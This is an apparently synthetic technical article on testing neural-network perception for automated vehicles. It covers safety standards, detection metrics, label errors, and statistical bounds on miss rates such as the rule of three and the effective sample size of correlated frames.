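# Verification and validation of learned perception components: probabilistic testing, scenario-based testing and synthetic data

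## What it means to verify and validate a learned perception component

Cars with automated driving functions, and increasingly aircraft and trains, use neural networks to find people, vehicles, runways and obstacles in sensor data. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on labelled examples rather than from an engineer. The perception component is the learned part of the system that turns camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into objects, free space or position estimates.

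Verifying a learned perception component means checking that it meets its stated requirements. Validating it means checking that meeting those requirements makes the system safe enough in real use. Both activities are old in safety engineering, but learned perception makes them hard because nobody can write down everything the network should do or tell from its code what it will do.

### From a camera frame to the planner

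A learned object detector takes a camera image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and outputs a list of detections. Each detection has a box around part of the image, a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Software then discards detections that score below a fixed threshold and passes on the rest, often after combining them with radar or lidar results. In a modular design, the motion planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from this list and never receives the image. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of this pipeline as its example, a learned pedestrian detector whose output feeds a conventionally programmed braking controller.

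Suppose one frame shows a parked van, a cyclist, a child at the kerb and a bus shelter with a life-size advertisement of a runner. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| In the scene | Detector output | Score | With threshold 0.5 | With threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | "Car", box fits | 0.97 | Correct | Correct |
| Cyclist | "Cyclist", box too far left | 0.81 | Localisation error | Localisation error |
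| Child at the kerb | "Pedestrian", box fits | 0.34 | False negative | Correct |
| Runner on the advertisement | "Pedestrian" | 0.41 | Rightly discarded | False positive |

A false negative is a real object missing from the accepted list, and a false positive is an accepted detection that matches no real object. In a localisation error, the object is real but its box has the wrong position or size. If the child is missing from the list, the planner won't slow down for the child. If the printed runner is on the list, the vehicle may brake hard unnecessarily, with traffic behind it. Lowering the threshold removes false negatives but adds false positives. In this frame, no threshold accepts the child and rejects the advertisement, because the advertisement has a higher score.

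A strict threshold can reject many correct detections. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, set a limit on the average share of wrong detections that a lidar car detector may pass to the planner. They then applied thresholds chosen under one condition, such as near distance, unchanged under another, such as far distance. When they counted frame by frame, the thresholds that still met the limit under the new condition rejected most of the correct detections. The planner would not have received those detections of real cars, so a low rate of wrong detections means little without knowing how many correct ones were also rejected.

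### What a test compares with what

To score a detector, testers need ground truth, the reference description of the scene. For recorded data, people usually supply it by drawing and labelling a box around every object. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume they share divided by the area or volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Patel and Jung count a detection as correct if its IoU with an annotated car is at least 0.5, and they allow each annotated car only one match. Under such a rule, the cyclist's misplaced box may count as a wrong detection and the cyclist as missed.

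Annotators also make mistakes. In one frame from the public KITTI dataset, Patel and Jung could not rule out that a detection counted as wrong was of a real object that the annotators had not marked.

Bennaceur and colleagues use notation from requirements engineering that helps separate verification from validation. R stands for what people want (the vehicle avoids collisions with pedestrians), S for what the machine must do (detect pedestrians, then brake), and D for assumptions about the surroundings (the pedestrian is visible). The safety claim is D, S ⊨ R, which means that wherever D holds, a machine that does S achieves R. Verification checks whether the component does its part of S, while validation checks whether S is enough for R and whether D is true of the roads on which the vehicle will drive. A vehicle can be unsafe even if its detector passes every verification test, for instance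 because the detector was tested on the assumption of clear air and the road has fog.

Engineers specify much of D as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they design the system for, such as road types, weather and speeds. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system designed only for freeways in daytime and good weather. A vehicle with this system has to detect when fog forms, and if it uses another learned component to do so, that component will also make errors.

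Perception tests can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores perception on fixed recordings. It is easy to repeat and gives every version of the network the same frames, but the vehicle's response cannot change what happens in the recording. A closed-loop test runs the whole system, in a simulator or on a track, so its actions affect the next sensor data. If the detector finds a pedestrian late, the car brakes late, and the next frame shows the pedestrian closer and larger.

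Bennaceur and colleagues tested their braking system in a driving simulator and varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction as well as the weather. The system sometimes failed to brake for small children, for pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They treated extreme fog differently, as a sign that the ODD needed a clearer boundary.

An open-loop score alone cannot show whether a vehicle is safe. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an April 2024 seminar of industrial and academic specialists. The participants held that safety is a property of the system and that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. The component has error rates, and how dangerous they are depends on the rest of the vehicle and the traffic around it.

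### Why conventional verification falls short

Developers of conventional safety-critical software start from safety requirements for the whole vehicle, refine them into requirements for each unit of code, and check every step against the one before. Reviewers read the code, and testers derive test cases from each requirement. In road vehicles, this practice follows ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

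Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed which of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262 an engineer could still apply to a learned component, weighting each method by the strength of its recommendation. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can no longer be used. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, about three quarters of the verification methods are lost, including inspections and walkthroughs, but almost all of the testing methods still apply. A neural pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. The scores are only a rough guide because they count methods, not the defects each would catch.

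The missing specification is the more fundamental of the two problems. No list of rules covers every pedestrian and excludes everything else, because people push prams, carry ladders, sit in wheelchairs, wear costumes and lie on the road. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests a partial rule: if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, software can discard taller "pedestrians" as false positives. Such a rule removes some errors, but a tester can't use it to derive the full set of cases that the detector must get right.

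Training examples replace the missing rules, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that they are a poor substitute. A specification can cover an infinite set of inputs, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains and may under-represent dangerous cases, which are often rare. Successful training also does not verify the network, because training fits the network to those same examples.

The network may also have learned the wrong pattern. The National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background to identify bears. Ordinary test photographs in which bears also tended to appear in snow would not have exposed this error.

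Code review does not help much here, because a detector's code specifies how to multiply matrices, not how to recognize pedestrians. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, ran an industrial bug-finding tool over the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights into the network. These defects all matter in a safety-critical product, but YOLO could still miss a child in the rain after they were fixed.

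Testers of conventional software can also use one test to infer how a program will handle similar inputs. If a program treats all speeds between 30 and 50 km/h with the same branch of code, a test at 40 is good evidence for 41. A network has no visible branches to support that inference. The National Academies note that its safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that inputs between training examples produce outputs between the corresponding labels. This assumption can fail, so a correct output on one image does not guarantee a correct output on a nearly identical one. Researchers have changed a classifier's answer with attacks that alter pixels slightly or put stickers on real objects. The National Academies put the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to such attacks, at not much more than 70 per cent. These attacks are deliberate worst cases,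 and ordinary camera noise is far less harmful.

### What formal proof covers

Mathematical proof can close the gap around a single image. The analyst takes an image x, chooses a small distance ε, and tries to prove that the network f gives the same answer for every image within that distance:

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the distance between two images, for example the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. A successful proof covers every image in the neighbourhood, which is more than anyone could test one by one.

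The size and shape of the neighbourhood limit what the proof covers. Heavy rain changes many pixels at once, in patterns that depend on the light and the lens, and a type of vehicle that nobody has photographed is not close to any image in the collection. Khlaaf and Ryan add that the choice of neighbourhood is arbitrary, and that no one can list in advance all the images around which the answer ought to stay constant. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same within the neighbourhood, so if the network is wrong about x, it gives the same wrong answer for every image in that neighbourhood.

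A more general kind of proof checks a network against written constraints. This works where engineers can state the function mathematically, but they cannot do that for "there is a car in this image". Paardekooper and Borth (2024), in *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, describe the obstacle as a semantic gap between the symbols people use to write requirements and ODDs, such as "pedestrian" and "wet road", and the statistics of raw data that the learned component works on.

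The proof methods also do not scale to large deep networks, according to the National Academies, which conclude that verification has to rely on testing. Participants in a seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues were similarly doubtful about formal models of neural networks. However, they knew of successful experiments with proofs about planning and decision-making software, and they expected formal methods to be useful for the monitors around a network.

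### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with components that break or contain mistakes. But a detector may miss a child at dusk without any hardware fault or coding error. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers this kind of hazard in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, such as a sensor's range. The standard excludes cyberattacks and the faults covered by ISO 26262.

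An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a triggering condition, a circumstance in the scene, turns it into hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but on a curve the radar can miss a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane. Whether anyone is hurt then depends on the surrounding traffic.

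Two cases from US roads show the two sorts of insufficiency. In March 2018, a test vehicle with an Uber driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The federal investigation report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Fortune (2019), the radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software then changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict her path. The investigators found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. This was a gap in the specification, so a test derived from the specification would also have left them out.

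The other case concerns poor visibility. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has investigated Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and names glare and airborne obscurants as conditions that degrade the cameras' performance. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses, in which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The alleged defect is that the system does not detect when its performance is degraded and warn the driver in time. This was still an allegation in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for the maximum detection distance separately in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

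ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the developer explicitly evaluates the risk in Area 2 and changes the function until that risk is acceptable. Nobody can evaluate Area 3 scenarios one by one, so the developer has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. When a test drive uncovers a new problem, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful repair then moves it to Area 1.

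The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. Removing a thousand rare scenarios from Area 3 may therefore improve safety less than removing a single common one, such as low sun on a commuter road.

### What each kind of test contributes

In probabilistic testing, testers draw inputs in the proportions found in real use, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability, with the confidence level that the sample supports. If the sample of real driving is fair and large enough, it includes situations that nobody thought to list, so the limit also covers Area 3.

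Scenario-based testing divides the ODD into situations and conditions, so that engineers can tell which of them a result covers and which they have not tested. If a detector misses most children at dusk, a table with a separate row for that condition will show the failure, while an average over a million frames can hide it.

Synthetic data provide inputs that testers cannot collect, or could collect only by putting someone in danger. A simulator can generate thousands of images of a child running in front of a moving car, or of the same street in different densities of fog, all with exact ground truth. Testers still need separate evidence of whether a network responds to a rendered child as it would to a real one.

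## From a safety target to a perception requirement that can be tested

People judge an automated vehicle's safety by its crashes per hour or per mile, but they test a detector by counting boxes in images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two claims from an earlier template for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images. The template does not connect the two, so nobody can tell whether 87 per cent is enough to meet the crash limit.

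ISO 21448 calls for a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, but developers have to choose the value and work out what it means for perception.

### From collisions per hour to missed encounters

The natural unit for this calculation is the encounter, one continuous episode in which the system must perceive a particular object to act safely. A vehicle misses an encounter with a pedestrian if its perception does not report that person in time for it to brake. The collision rate from missed detections is then a product of three factors:

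collisions per hour = encounters per hour × P(miss per encounter) × P(collision, given a miss)

Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer accepts at most 10⁻⁸ pedestrian collisions per hour from missed detections, that the vehicle has 0.5 encounters per hour, and that 10 per cent of missed encounters end in a collision. The miss probability can then be at most 10⁻⁸ / (0.5 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, or one miss in five million encounters.

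Each factor needs its own evidence. In a city centre with five encounters per hour, the limit falls from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸. If half of all missed encounters end in a collision instead of a tenth, it falls from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁸. The share that end in a collision depends on speed, on the planner and on whether pedestrians jump back, so the requirement can change even if the detector stays the same. The 10⁻⁸ is also only part of the total risk the manufacturer accepts, because planning errors and brake failures cause collisions too.

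The limit applies to the vehicle's perception as a whole. If a radar detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians the camera detector misses, the camera detector can miss up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ of its encounters. But the developer has to measure the radar's success on the encounters the camera detector missed, because a pedestrian half hidden by a van may be hard for both sensors to detect.

### Why a per-frame miss rate is not enough

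Test reports usually give the miss rate per frame, which does not determine how often the detector misses a whole encounter. Suppose the detector gets five frames between the moment a pedestrian comes into view and the last moment at which braking helps, and that it misses a visible pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames. It misses the encounter only if it misses all five. The probability of this is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the frames fail independently, which is 2,000 times better than the requirement, but 10⁻² if they fail together, which is 50,000 times worse.

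Neighbouring frames show the same person in the same coat under the same light, so their errors are almost certainly correlated to some degree. A thousand consecutive frames are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand separate encounters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports long runs of errors in public driving data. In one recording, a real car in the vehicle's own lane had no matching detection for about 16 seconds. In another, a phantom object stayed 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 frames.

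Salay and colleagues therefore write requirements for patterns of errors over several frames, such as "a miss within 20 m of the vehicle in at least 30 per cent of the frames". They pair each pattern with a driving situation in which it would cause a crash. For a vehicle waiting to turn left, analysts work out which sequences of missed or misplaced oncoming cars would make it turn too early. They then bound how often the situation occurs, how often the pattern occurs and how often the two together lead to a crash, much as in the pedestrian calculation. They break down the bound on the pattern by conditions that affect perception, and then into per-frame error rates that testers can measure.

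The method works only if the analysts have found all the dangerous patterns for each situation, and the template includes a separate claim that they have. It also assumes that the other parts of the vehicle work as designed, so a camera that sometimes fails needs its own term in the calculation.

### What average precision measures

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of accepted detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. For each object class, testers plot precision against recall as they lower the confidence threshold, and take the area under the curve as the average precision (AP). The mAP is the mean of the APs over all classes.

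The result depends on the rule for matching detected boxes to real objects. On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, a detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the centre of a real object of the same class. Testers calculate average precision for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and average the four results (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). The dataset's original paper, *nuScenes* (2019), uses distance because pedestrians and bicycles have such small footprints that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the real one at all.

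The benchmark's main score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), also covers the quality of the correct detections:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Half of the score therefore depends on finding objects and half on estimating these properties accurately.

Both scores give the same weight to near and distant objects. In the frame with the child at the kerb, the detector assigns the printed runner a higher confidence than the child, so precision at full recall is one half and the AP for pedestrians is 0.5. The AP would still be 0.5 if the child stood behind a fence 60 m away.

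AP also summarizes the detector's behaviour over all confidence thresholds, but the vehicle uses only one. Two detectors with the same mAP can therefore miss very different shares of pedestrians on the road.

### Requirements by distance and class

The simplest alternative is a separate requirement for each object class and distance. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that a performance specification give a detection range for each scenario, together with bounds on uncertainty and timing.

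Stopping distance gives a lower limit for that range. A vehicle with speed v, delay t between sensor and brakes, and deceleration a needs

R = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², R is about 8 m at 30 km/h, 20 m at 50 km/h and 73 m at 100 km/h. The detector has to report the pedestrian before the distance falls to R, with some margin for a slippery road. A testable requirement for the example might read: at up to 50 km/h, in dry daylight, the component reports every pedestrian who is at least half visible before the distance falls to 30 m, in all but 2 of 10 million encounters. The requirement would also need a limit on position error. Salay and colleagues cite a study of a pedestrian detector that set this limit at 50 cm.

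Late detections need attention even when the vehicle passes the test. *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* describes tests in which Hsu drove eleven vehicles with pedestrian emergency braking towards a test pedestrian at 40 km/h, using the collision warning as the sign of detection. Some vehicles took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing, and night-time results differed markedly from daylight results. Hsu recommends recording the response time as well as pass or fail.

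### Weighting errors by their consequences

Distance is only a rough guide to danger, because a parked car at 10 m may matter less than an oncoming one at 40 m. Many researchers therefore weight each miss by the object's relevance, but they disagree about what relevance means. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes safety-based definitions, under which an object is relevant if missing it could have safety-critical consequences. It instead defines relevance as the object's effect on the vehicle's driving. A slow lorry far ahead may make the vehicle change lanes, which makes it relevant in the second sense, even though missing it for a second would endanger nobody.

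*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a safety-based weighting to score perception. In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, giving it a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 55.6 per cent. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist whom a collision would probably kill. The score makes this dangerous scene easy to find, but it does not measure how often such scenes occur.

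Kaul and colleagues express the consequence of a miss in physical units. For a stationary object straight ahead at distance R, the stopping formula gives the braking that the vehicle needs to avoid it:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

At 50 km/h and with the same delay of 0.3 s, stopping before an object 30 m away requires a deceleration of about 3.7 m/s². At 15 m, it requires 8.9 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that they take as the physical limit. They score a miss by the highest deceleration required while the detector misses the object. For a phantom, they multiply the average deceleration by the duration. The 19-second phantom never required more than 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but the total speed loss was 26 km/h.

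Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public dataset, fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, and the filter for possible collisions uses no information about lanes or traffic rules. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out errors worth studying, but do not regard them as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

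The shape of an error also matters, because a predicted box can overlap a nearby obstacle well and still stop short of the side that faces the vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a score based on constraints that target this error and checks it against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation.

### Scores that use a planner

Another approach is to let a planner show which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories to predict where a vehicle will go next, given a map and the objects around it. The network outputs a probability for each 30 cm square of road at each quarter-second over the next four seconds. To score a detector, they run the network twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and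 compare the two predictions. Their score is the planning KL-divergence (PKL):

PKL = Σ over future times of D(P‖Q), with D(P‖Q) = Σ over squares of P × log(P/Q)

P is the prediction from the true objects and Q the prediction from the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and larger values are worse. Although nobody programmed the network to treat near or fast objects as more important, missing them raises PKL more than missing distant or slow ones. NDS stays roughly the same in both cases.

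Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, using 75 scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 responses. Some workers' comments suggest that they misunderstood the task. The survey also measured intuitions about danger, not crashes.

### What the comparisons found

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) recalculated PKL for all entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. The ranking by PKL was close to the ranking by mAP, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical order). Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, however, the correlation was only 0.47. Both scores therefore separate poor detectors from good ones, but they often rank the good ones differently, which matters to a manufacturer choosing among them.

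Guo and colleagues' night results show a weakness of PKL. For one lidar detector, mAP fell from 0.53 over all scenes to 0.37 at night, but PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. They suggest that planning was easier at night because the roads were emptier. If so, a good PKL may reflect quiet streets rather than good detection. PKL can also miss errors that leave the planned path unchanged. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example in which phantom objects near the vehicle hardly altered its behaviour but greatly changed the costs the planner weighed.

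In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) compared detector scores with driving results in a simulator. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and again at the end, and put all 16 versions into the same driving system. With each version, the system drove 36 routes in dense traffic. The table shows how strongly each detector score correlated with the driving results. The driving score combines route completion with collisions and traffic violations.

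| Score on recorded data | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| AP weighted towards near objects | Lower than for AP | 0.96 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Difference between end points of planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Weighting by distance predicted collisions best, and the planner-based scores predicted them worst. Those scores were simple differences between paths, not PKL, and all the detectors were tested with the same planner, so the result does not show that planner-based scores are worse in general. The high correlations for AP also call for some caution, because half of the detectors had completed only half of their training, and a wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain, as the drop from 0.93 to 0.47 on nuScenes suggests.

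mAP and NDS are therefore reasonable for quick comparisons during development, because Schreier and colleagues computed the scores in about four minutes but needed three days to test one detector in the simulator. None of these scores is the probability of missing an encounter, though, so testers have to count encounters and misses to check the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Where ground truth comes from

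To count misses, testers need to know who was there. Human annotators can label the recordings without extra equipment, often starting from boxes that software proposes, but they see only what the vehicle's sensors recorded. If a pedestrian in dark clothing is invisible in the images and returns too few laser points, the annotators will probably miss that person too.

Better sensors can provide an independent reference. Satellite receivers with correction signals can locate a test pedestrian or car to within a few centimetres, but buildings and trees disturb the signals. The data also cover only the people and vehicles equipped with receivers, and a receiver in a backpack changes how a pedestrian looks to the detector. Drones and cameras on buildings record ordinary traffic from above, including many people whom a parked van hides from the vehicle, but treetops and bridges block their view.

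Offline algorithms are cheaper for large fleets. They can use more computing time than the vehicle has, and also later frames. If a shape at 60 m becomes recognizable as a pedestrian only at 20 m, the algorithm can follow it back through the recording and label the earlier frames. Developers can also compare several sensors and treat the majority as correct, but this method finds no error when most sensors miss the same person.

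### How label errors distort low failure rates

A label error in one encounter out of 100,000 hardly affects a measured recall of 95 per cent, but it can overwhelm a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Let p be the true miss probability per encounter, m the share of missed encounters that the labels also omit, and f the rate of false labels that the detector rightly ignores, such as a shadow marked as a pedestrian. The measured miss rate is then approximately

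p × (1 − m) + f

If the true miss rate p is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter and the rate of false misses f is 10⁻⁵, the measured rate is about 10⁻⁵, roughly fifty times too high. Testers can correct this with moderate effort. Ten million encounters would produce about a hundred apparent misses, and they can check each one to find the two or so that are real.

Omitted labels are more dangerous than false ones because they make the detector look better and leave testers nothing to review. If annotators overlook half of the people the detector misses, the true miss rate is twice the measured one, even after testers remove every false label. This share, m, is likely to be high where annotators start from the boxes of a similar detector. To estimate it, testers can record a sample of the same encounters with a reference that has different weaknesses, such as a drone, and count the people who appear only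 in that recording.

### Checks that need no labels

Some errors can be detected from a perception component's output alone. If a detector reports a pedestrian at 25 m in ten frames, nothing in the next two, and the same pedestrian again after that, it got some of those frames wrong unless something briefly blocked the view. Output that shows a pedestrian moving 5 m in a tenth of a second must also be wrong. Engineers can write such temporal consistency rules in a formal notation and check them on any amount of unlabelled driving data.

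A metamorphic test changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct answer is known, then compares the outputs for the two versions. A slight change in brightness, for example, should leave the detections unchanged, and mirroring the image should move the boxes to the mirrored positions. A mirroring test might have exposed the weakness that Bennaceur and colleagues found in their braking system, which sometimes failed for pedestrians crossing from left to right. If a test expects the same detections, the change must not alter the correct answer. Light artificial rain should not affect the detection of a pedestrian at 15 m, but fog dense enough to hide the pedestrian changes what a camera can reasonably detect.

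Both kinds of check find inconsistency, but a detector can be consistently wrong. If it never reports a child at the kerb, there is no track to break off. If it misses the child in both the original and the mirrored image, the two outputs agree. The number of violations therefore gives no upper limit on the number of missed encounters, although developers can use each violation to see where to look for a fault.

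## Estimating a failure probability from test data

Setting an upper limit on missed encounters requires probabilistic testing. Testers draw trials at random from the operational profile, which describes how likely each kind of input is in real use.

For the pedestrian detector, a trial is one encounter, and a failure is an encounter in which the detector does not report the pedestrian before the distance falls to 30 m. Testers have to fix both definitions before they see any results. Otherwise they can decide after each miss that the pedestrian was too well hidden to count.

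### From a count to an upper bound

If every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of failures X in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Testers know k and want a limit on p. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value p_U at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

P(X ≤ k, if p = p_U) = 0.05

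If p were higher than p_U, such a good result would be even less likely. Software computes p_U as the 95 per cent quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-sided version for the errors of a camera-based position estimator. Statisticians call the bound exact because it does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

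With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to

p_U = 3/n

This is the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug developers also use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the bound is 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 10,000 encounters. That is 500 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the pedestrian example. Meeting that limit would take 15 million encounters without a miss.

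| Misses in 30,000 encounters | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

*From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin* (2025) uses a common shortcut for the upper bound on the failure probability, which adds a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to the observed failure rate p̂, where n is the number of trials. The shortcut is unsuitable for rare failures because when no failures are observed, p̂ is 0 and so is the upper bound, even after only ten trials.

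The 95 per cent means that if many teams tested their detectors this way, at most 5 per cent would report a bound below the true miss probability. It does not mean that this detector's miss probability has a 95 per cent chance of being below 10⁻⁴. That claim would need a prior distribution for p, as in Bayesian methods.

Testers also have to consider how often an adequate detector would fail the test by chance. If the limit on the miss probability is 0.001, testers can demonstrate it with 2,995 encounters and no misses, but a detector with a true miss probability of 0.0005 would pass only 22 per cent of the time. To raise that to 80 per cent, they need about 19,500 encounters and can accept up to 12 misses. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) plans tests for the same limit and the same 80 per cent, and describes the sample sizes as practically manageable.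 A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is 5,000 times stricter and requires a sample 5,000 times as large.

### What the bound takes for granted

The detector must stay the same throughout the test and afterwards. A software update or a different camera changes p, so the old count is weak evidence about the new system. The labels must reveal every miss. Testers must choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep testing until the bound falls below the limit, they give a bad detector many chances to pass, and the error rate of the procedure rises above 5 per cent.

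The trials must also be independent and match real use. Perception tests often violate both conditions, because frames come in long recordings and developers record where it is convenient.

### Correlated frames

Suppose testers take n frames from clips of m frames each. The effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

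Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters (here, clips). The denominator is the design effect, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains its use in the same form for students taught in groups.

Take one million frames in 5,000 clips of 200, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, which leaves about 10,000 effective trials. If the detector makes no errors, the bound is therefore about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and not 3 × 10⁻⁶. Even a small correlation matters in long clips:

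| ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 334,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 48,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Testers can calculate ρ from a measured design effect, but only if some frames fail, because otherwise the data have no variation from which to estimate the design effect. The formula also describes the variance of an average, so using n_eff in the rule of three is only an approximation. The safe choice is ρ = 1, which counts each clip as one trial. The bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ then holds for any correlation within clips, as long as the clips are independent of each other.

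Counting scenes rather than frames leaves few trials in public datasets. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluates its method on 6,019 nuScenes frames, which come from only 150 scenes. To get confidence intervals, it draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, recalculates the score on all their evaluated frames, and repeats this 2,000 times. Even if no failure occurred in the 150 scenes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2 per cent on the failure probability per scene.

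Scenes from the same drive can resemble one another too. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore resamples whole driving logs as well as scenes, and the log-based intervals for some of its reported changes in driving scores include zero. Outside driving, Maheshwari's *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) uses 27,000 trials from 704 household videos. Resampling by video made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, as if there had been only about 6,000 independent trials.

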